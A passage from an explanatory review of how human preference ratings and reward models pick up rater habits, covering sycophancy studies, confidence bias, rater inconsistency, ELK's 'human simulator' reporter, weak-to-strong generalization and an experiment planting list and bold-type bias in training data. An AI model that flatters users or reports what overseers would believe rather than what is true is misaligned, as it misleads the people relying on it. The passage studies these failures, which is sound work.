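Reclaimed slurs are harder to label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the groups that three slurs target to judge 100 posts per slur. For each post, six to nine annotators said whether a moderation system should report it if the author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. Annotators often changed their answers depending on the assumed author, and they still agreed little with one another. Average agreement across the questions was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and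 1 is perfect.

Perspective's scores for the n-word differed on average by 0.14 from the share of annotators who wanted a report if the author was not Black, and by 0.42 if the author was Black. The comparison is rough because Perspective's scores are not calibrated to such shares, but they clearly fit the annotators' judgments much better when the author is assumed not to be Black.

The label in this study combines two targets. Whether the author meant the word as an attack depends on the author and the situation, but the annotators saw only the text. One annotator took a post to be about Beyoncé, while another found it meaningless. A model that treated these answers as two perspectives would preserve a misunderstanding that a little context could have cleared up.

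Whether members of the group accept the word from one another is a different question, because the answer lies in how they react to it. Knowing more about the author would not remove disagreement about this, and interviews with the annotators suggest that some of the disagreement comes from their personal histories with the word. To measure this disagreement, a developer would need a representative sample of the community. Chance and colleagues did not seek one, and six to nine volunteers from AI research networks cannot provide it.

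## What human preference ratings record

A preference pair records which answer a rater chose but doesn't separately measure how good either answer was. How much the choice reveals about quality depends on what the rater noticed, could check and cared about.

### The making of a preference pair

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes how companies obtain these comparisons. The data for the most popular chatbots come from professional workforces, often through vendors. Buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, typically a long document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks and deliver weekly batches of data. Buyers throw out more of the data from early batches, when the two sides are still working out what they want.

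For each comparison, the model in training or a closely related one writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater marks on a scale which is better and by how much. On a five-point scale, the ends mean that one answer is much better and the middle is a tie. An eight-point scale has no middle, so a rater who sees no difference still has to pick one answer. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to "A" or "B" before they train the reward model, which removes the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. The ratings also only compare the two answers with each other, so if both are wrong, one is still labeled as preferred.

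Some comparisons come from ordinary users. OpenAI sometimes asks ChatGPT users which of two answers is better, and visitors to the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between answers from different models. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT comparison in which the two answers are so similar in content that there is little reason to prefer either.

The rater who chooses between answers may also have written the prompt. In an early interface at Anthropic, raters talked with a model and chose between its answers. An answer that agrees with the user therefore agrees with the person rating it. Lambert lists it as an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether someone other than the prompt's writer should choose, to avoid sycophancy.

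Outsiders know less about how long raters have to compare each pair of responses and whether they may look things up. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has published all its human preference data along with its collection methods.

### Four things a choice can record

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. The rater may have checked that the answer was better, for example by redoing a calculation. Checking takes effort, so they may instead have relied on surface signs of quality, such as a confident tone or neat headings. They may also have favored the answer that agreed with their own view, or had no preference and picked one because the form required it.

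Agreement with the rater is a source of label bias if developers want accurate answers, but it is part of the target if they want to predict how satisfied that rater will be.

A made-up example shows how checked quality and surface signs combine. One answer is wrong but confident, and the other is correct but cautious. Raters catch the error with probability v and then choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose the confident answer with probability s. Then

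P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − v) × s

When raters compare a correct answer with a more confident wrong one, they may choose the correct answer if they catch the error and otherwise lean towards the confident one. If they catch 40% of errors, and choose the confident answer 65% of the time when they miss the error, the wrong answer wins 39% of the time. It would win only 21% of the time if the correct answer were the confident one, so these raters reward both accuracy and confidence. On a harder question, where they catch only 10% of errors, the confident wrong answer wins 58.5% of the time. With the same preference for confidence, raters have to catch just over 23% of errors for the correct answer to win a majority. Evidence that raters prefer correct answers on easy questions therefore doesn't show that they prefer them on hard ones.

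### Confident wording and missed errors

Two studies from 2023 used models that are now outdated, but much of the later work builds on them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Making false statements or misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less.

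Carelessness doesn't explain this well. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers to a different request, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. But raters also marked them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of specific errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, then checked a subset of 300 texts for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed many false statements, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more false statements in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased, but this reversal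 is hard to explain if tone had no effect.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). This is weaker evidence of a rater habit, because better answers may sound more assertive.

### Agreement with the user

The other 2023 study asked whether raters reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted the formula

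P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of the corresponding feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores written as a weighted sum of the features.

The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset. No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters also favored truthful answers when the other features were equal.

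Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They could not use the internet or other fact-checking tools. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

These crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so they had no stake in hearing that it was right. Some may have believed it themselves, and others probably couldn't tell which answer was true. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raters mistake convincing errors for the truth than that they want chatbots to agree with them.

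In a newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved agreement from flattery. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

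| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, which weakens the claim that raters generally reward flattery. But Arena voters favored agreement even more when users made invalid moral claims, so deserved agreement can't explain their votes.

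HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, and Arena visitors voted for whichever answer they liked. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these setups led people to judge in different roles. The formula in the 2023 study holds its other features fixed when it estimates the effect of any one of the 23, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' margins don't hold length or other features fixed, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

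### Finding preferences nobody thought to look for

Both 2023 studies tested features that the researchers had chosen in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) learned features from the data instead. They converted each answer into an embedding and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represented each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model described the features in words, and a regression estimated how each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred when both answers were the same length.

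| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
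| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The HH-RLHF raters' dislike of uncertainty fits the earlier finding about assertive wording. But many preferences differ between groups. Informal language helps an answer on Arena and Reddit but hurts it in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. A developer who mixes several datasets may therefore train on contradictory labels.

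These are correlations, and the figure for sustainability shows how they can mislead. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. The annotators were probably penalizing irrelevance, which is a reasonable judgment of quality. (Whether a reward model learns the reason or only the pattern is a separate question.)

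Many of the refusals that lost on Arena correctly declined a harmful request, while the winning answer complied. These votes may accurately record what the visitors wanted, but they are biased labels if the target property includes safety.

Raters also can't express a preference about something that doesn't vary among the answers they see, so the choice of answers limits what the labels can record. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in content.

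### One greeting, three scores

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no preferences to record, although all these studies assume they do. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, or changed their answers when the wording changed.

They looked for such behavior in PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They first paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

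Some of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the PRISM count may reflect real differences in answer quality, because similar prompts can get better or worse answers. Only 65 of the pairs had identical prompts and identical answers, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In each of these 44 cases, one person had scored the same exchange twice, and the two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the greeting "Hello", with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

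Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four response types.

| Response type | Meaning | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
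| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | 1 | Use for training |

The greeting is their main example of a non-attitude. Their example of a constructed preference is a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another. Their example of a measurement artifact is an answer that only repeated the question and received scores of 47 and 1. The one genuine preference concerned a chatbot that agreed with a political statement and received scores of 63 and 85.

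The table can't show how common each type is in preference data, because it includes only inconsistent ratings and so excludes people with stable preferences. Each case is also a pair of ratings, so the person who scored the greeting three times can account for three cases.

The researchers also sorted cases by whether they could imagine a stable preference about the content. That rule largely explains why they classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But a rater who saw the same greeting beside a better answer one day and a worse one the next might have had a consistent reason to change its score.

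### Same request, different words

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers checked consistency using seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in how harmful they were. For the equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. For the other four pairs, annotators rated the prompt judged less harmful as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

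The averages show which of these inconsistencies matter for training. Two of the equivalent pairs had similar shares of large differences.

| Equivalent prompts | Differences above 30 points | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

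For the app, individual differences nearly canceled, so the average over many annotators would be about the same for either wording. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. If the two requests really are equally dangerous, this difference is label bias. But one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some people might reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more worrying than trying to maximize power output.

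A small survey by the same team also found that wording affected ratings. Two of its 15 participants (about 13%) were inconsistent.

### What happens without the least consistent annotators

The most striking result of Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

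inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings

A value near 1 means someone's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five people from each half, and compared their majority judgments with those of five people drawn from everyone. The majority judgment changed on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

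The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful by 13 points on average, so excluding the others makes the labels stricter. This doesn't show that the stricter labels are more accurate. Suppose one annotator gives 60 to every prompt about theft, while another gives 10 to a question about shoplifting statistics and 90 to a plan for an armed robbery. The measure can count the more discerning annotator as less consistent. A random split would also flip some prompts close to the 50-point cutoff, so inconsistency may not explain all the changes.

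The result shows that the choice of annotators can change safety labels when only a few people rate each prompt. Screening annotators by background would not solve this, because demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves a reward model.

### What consistency tests miss

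A consistency test repeats a question, rewords it, reverses the order of the answers or asks several questions about the same value. These tests can expose random answers and some effects of presentation, but they can't show whether a stable answer measures the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each person may answer consistently even though they are judging different properties.

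Tests that repeat a question to check a rater's consistency miss many rater habits. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every time, while a careful rater who finds two answers almost equal may fail. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore leave a larger share of raters who rely on such habits.

Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that the inconsistencies average out over many ratings and existing training works well enough. They reply that some of the inconsistencies are systematic. Suppose 80% of raters who have a preference choose answer A, but one rater in five has none. If those without a preference pick at random, the damage is small, because A still wins 74% of the time and the Bradley–Terry formula only gives it a smaller lead. If they all pick the longer answer instead, the damage is greater, because A wins 84% of the time when it is longer and 64%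 when it is shorter.

Others argue that better statistical models could account for the problem, for example by giving each annotator their own error rate. The researchers agree that such models could help but say the four response types need different treatment. A larger noise term can reduce the weight of a meaningless rating but can't correct for a misleading question. They also point out that the less consistent annotators were more lenient, which a model of random error would not predict. That point depends on how well they measured consistency.

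Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. A few careless workers therefore can't be the whole cause, but an attentive person may still skim a greeting.

They answer the concern about cost by saying that developers can start small. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also argue that safety training and personalization still depend on human judgment, in response to the suggestion that human ratings will matter less as developers train on answers that software can check. They concede that nobody knows how common these failures are in other datasets or how much they affect the finished models.

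### Can stress change what raters prefer?

A rater's preferences might also shift with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. The hypothesis is untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see disturbing material under time pressure, and little direct evidence comes from preference rating.

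If strain did have this effect, collecting more labels would not remove it. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain changes their chance of choosing an answer by δ, the overall chance changes by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, regardless of the number of raters.

One of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is that raters' preference for validation grows as they see more distressing content. To test this, researchers would need each rater's choices and assignment history, which companies don't publish. They would also have to separate the effect of strain from the effect of changes in the prompts, because a rater who moves from coding questions to conversations about grief has good reason to start preferring warmer answers.

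## Whether reward models learn rater habits

A reward model trained on raters' choices could learn what makes an answer good or what makes raters choose it. The two functions fit the data equally well wherever raters choose the better answer.

Held-out ratings can't show whether a reward model has learned to judge quality or to copy the raters' habits. Suppose raters choose the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs and a longer but worse answer in the other 20. A reward model that judged quality perfectly would agree with the raters on 80 pairs, while one that had also learned their preference for length would agree on all 100. A developer who compares the two models on held-out ratings will therefore pick the one that prefers longer answers.

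### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a general version of this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

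Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator outputs what a person watching the video would believe. If a burglar takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

If the people who label the training cases never make a mistake, the two reporters have identical training loss. If the labelers do make mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues don't predict that training would produce a human simulator. They want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can find one plausible way for it to fail.

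The human simulator is hard to rule out by changing the training objective. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would think possible, so its answers would vary without revealing the predictor's latent knowledge.

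A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which may already have information about which of two answers is correct. Training on ratings could teach the model to use that information, or it could teach the model to predict raters' judgments.

### Students that outperform their supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a strong model copies the mistakes of a weak supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. They then calculated

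performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a model's accuracy on the correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the supervised models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

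The students did copy some errors, as shown by how often their agreement with the supervisor exceeded the supervisor's accuracy. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share a mistake in at least 10% of cases. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the typical recovery for the largest student and smallest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80%.

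These results show that a model doesn't have to inherit all the errors in its labels, but not that a reward model can outperform its raters. In the reward-modeling task, the "correct" labels were human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would predict the raters' choices, including those that came from habit, as well as a model trained directly on their ratings.

Human errors may also be easier to learn than a small model's errors because, as Burns and colleagues warn, future models will probably have a good internal picture of human behavior. Their early experiments suggest that students do better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, and a preference for longer answers is very easy to imitate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) supports this concern by showing mathematically that, for a simple kind of student, only part of a supervisor's error passes to the student,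 so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. Raters with scattered mistakes could therefore be better teachers than more accurate raters who all favor long answers.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most work in this area assumes clean data, although in practice the supervisor and the data are often systematically biased.

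Newer methods recover much more of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% at best. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% within five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, searched without labels for a direction in the student's internal states that seemed to separate true from false. It then gave more weight to the supervisor's labels when they agreed with that direction. This method comes closer to ARC's goal because it uses the student's knowledge to correct the supervisor.

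But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their scores, which depended on the correct labels. A developer who has only raters' choices can't select a method that way. Another of the agents' methods had recovered 78%. The researchers also tried it on a helpfulness dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

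Good results on one dataset can also fail to transfer to others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as harmlessness. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on held-out pairs from its own dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. They improved transfer in many cases by keeping the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. One student trained this way still did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on another dataset, despite beating it slightly on its own. This suggests that reward models partly learn patterns specific to a dataset. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, though, because raters for different datasets may want different things.

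### Three sources of bias in a reward model

When a reward model favors some feature of an answer for reasons other than quality, there are three possible sources.

- Raters may have the habit themselves. For example, they may like lists and choose an answer partly because it has one.
- The feature may coincide with something else that raters acted on. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability often lost, probably because they were off topic. A reward model that learned to penalize the subject itself would give a low score to a good answer about recycling.
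- The reward model may have inherited the preference from the pretrained language model it started as.

The table shows what one would expect to see in each case.

| Source | Raters compare answers that differ only in the feature | Same pretrained model, different preference data | Same preference data, different pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater habit | They favor the feature | Bias remains if the new raters share the habit | Bias remains |
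| Coincidence in the dataset | They show no such preference | Bias disappears or changes | Bias remains |
| Pretrained model | They may or may not favor it | Bias remains, though more data may weaken it | Bias changes |

A feature can have more than one source. For example, raters may slightly prefer lists while the pretrained model already favors them. No study discussed here makes all three comparisons for a single feature, so identifying the source often requires combining results from several studies.

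### Length and formatting

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 and 2024 that found that length correlated with the preference labels and that models favored longer answers even when the extra words added little. By 2024, researchers had proposed reward models that separate length from quality and a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that controls for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) tested five strong recent reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found biases toward the style of particular models and toward answers in a particular position.

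Part of the preference for length is already in the ratings. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analyzes almost 50,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Preferred answers were also more likely to contain lists (39% against 32%) and bold type (7.6% against 4.5%). These averages don't show that visitors wanted length or formatting for its own sake, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

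Zhang and colleagues then tested reward models on pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. The table shows the results for FsfairX, a reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs from a mixture of sources. The middle columns show how common each feature was in those training pairs.

| Feature | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Test pairs in which FsfairX favored the feature |
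|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model favored the four features that were more common in the preferred answers in its training data and disfavored the two that were less common. This is good evidence that the data determined the direction of its preferences, although other reward models in the study didn't all match their data as closely.

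The last column makes the biases look larger than they may be, because it counts wins and ignores their size. If a reward model adds just 0.1 points for bold type, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 52.5% of raters will prefer the bold answer. But if the two answers are otherwise identical, the bold one will get the higher score every time. A win rate of 95.5% therefore shows a consistent preference that may still be small. (A small preference can matter a great deal once a policy trains against it.)

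### Planting a habit in the data

Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a bias to see how much data it takes. From a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored, they removed every example that contained the feature they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model favors lists | Reward model favors bold type |
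|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The largest dose in the table was at most about 500 planted pairs. The researchers changed only these pairs, so the experiment shows directly that a preference in the labels can bias the reward model.

The experiment doesn't show how strongly real habits affect reward models. In a planted pair, the answers differ only in the feature, so nothing else can explain the label. The researchers also removed the examples that might have taught the model otherwise. In ordinary preference data, an answer with a list usually differs from the other answer in other ways too, and some answers with lists lose.

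The reward model still favored bold type 57.5% of the time when its preference data contained no bold type. This remaining bias can't come from how the labels treated bold answers, so it may come from the pretrained model. The evidence is weak, however, because 57.5% of 200 test pairs is only about two standard errors above an even split.

### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's preferences with reward models' scores on the same edited answers. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of the feature. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork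 preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. People slightly disliked these features overall, while the reward model clearly favored them. On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons.

The averages combine features with very different results. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. For sycophancy, they chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but often on different questions, so they still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs.

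The reward models came closest to people on list structure, disagreeing with them on 12.6% of pairs. Both the models and people favored the structured version about 90% of the time, so they would have disagreed on about 19% of pairs even if their choices had been independent. The models had therefore learned that people usually prefer lists, but they were only somewhat better than chance at identifying the pairs where people didn't.

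The training data help to explain some of these results. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list, it was labeled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, the figure was 54.4%. People also preferred lists in the edited pairs, as one would expect if raters had a real habit of favoring them. But people chose jargon less often in the edited pairs than in the training labels, which suggests that the link between jargon and the labels was a coincidence. Expert answers may tend to be both correct and technical, and raters may have chosen them for being correct.

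One weakness of this comparison is that the people who judged the edited pairs had not labeled the training data. Another is that some of the edits were extreme. One edit turned a remark about healthy blood pressure into a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which a rater who likes a few technical terms might still reject.

The reward models' preference for vague answers is harder to explain. They favored vague answers far more than people did, even though vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices in the edited pairs. Vague answers often touch on many topics, so the reward models may have scored them as thorough. The preference could also come from the pretrained models, but the study didn't test this.

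These reward models seem to have learned features that often accompany the answers raters prefer, and to reward those features even when raters wouldn't. This behavior matches neither of ARC's two reporters. A reward model that judged quality would not favor padding or empty jargon, and one that simulated raters well would reject them when raters do.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored those two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench,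 a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The experiment shows that new data can reduce a bias, but not that the old data caused it, since the same training might also weaken a preference inherited from pretraining.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model may also learn facts about how a dataset was made. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such patterns in PRISM and in the English-language part of Community Alignment. They trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. Each user's pairs were in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For every pair, they calculated

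counterfactual memorization = average P(user's choice), pair in training − average P(user's choice), pair held out

where P(user's choice) is the probability the reward model gives to the answer the user chose. Suppose this probability averages 0.90 when the pair is in the training data and 0.40 when it isn't. The difference is 0.50, which means that the model had to memorize the choice because its general rules pointed the other way. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the model could predict the choice almost as well without having seen it. A difference near zero can also mean that the model did badly both times, so the researchers examined the two averages separately as well.

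They then measured 84 features of each answer, added information about users and conversations, and trained a small neural network to predict the two averages and the difference between them. They used SHAP, a standard method of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each feature mattered. Together, the features explained between a third and nearly two-thirds of the variation.

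In PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written the answer. The reward model wasn't given their names, but it could recognize their styles, and it ranked the models much as users did. When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, the reward model predicted that choice somewhat worse if the pair was in its training data and much worse if it wasn't. It had apparently learned which styles users usually prefer and then memorized the exceptions in its training data.

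This can happen even if raters have no such habit. If one model usually writes better answers, raters who judge each answer on its merits will usually choose that model, and its style will become a sign of quality. That sign is useful as long as the same models are being compared, but it is misleading when a usually good model makes a mistake or a poor answer imitates a good model's style.

In Community Alignment, all the answers came from one model, so its style couldn't play this role. Information about users mattered more. The reward model did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, although it was never told anyone's education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. Unlike the other users, nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, which was added to include more people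 with less education.

The researchers conclude that the reward models memorized an artifact of recruitment. That is possible, but education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the result could also reflect a real difference in what less educated people prefer. A few of the less educated users came from the first wave, and comparing them with the rest might help separate the two explanations.

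By contrast, the reward models relied on length and compliance with the user's request more for unseen pairs than for pairs in their training data. They predicted that the longer answer would win and had to memorize cases in which users chose a short one, sometimes a single word. They also predicted that a compliant answer would beat a refusal. Both tendencies exist in the data, but the reward models applied them too widely. Sycophancy played only a small part. Wins by answers that adopted the user's framing without question were harder for the reward models to predict in unseen pairs.

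Reward models also memorized pairs where the user had a strong preference more than close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, since obvious cases should follow from general rules. They included preference strength in the training objective for PRISM, so some of the effect there is unsurprising. But it also appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective didn't include preference strength.

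The study has other limits. The main reward model had only one billion parameters, though a smaller number of runs with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results. To study memorization, the researchers trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy was best after one. Each pair was held out only five times, so the estimate for each pair is noisy. The SHAP values show which features correlate with the reward model's behavior, not which ones cause it. To test the effect of a writer's style, researchers could rewrite the same content in the styles of different models and compare the scores.

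### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied biases that come from pretraining rather than from the raters or the preference data. They compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Each reward model scored every possible one-word answer in its vocabulary to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

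Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, and their top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.
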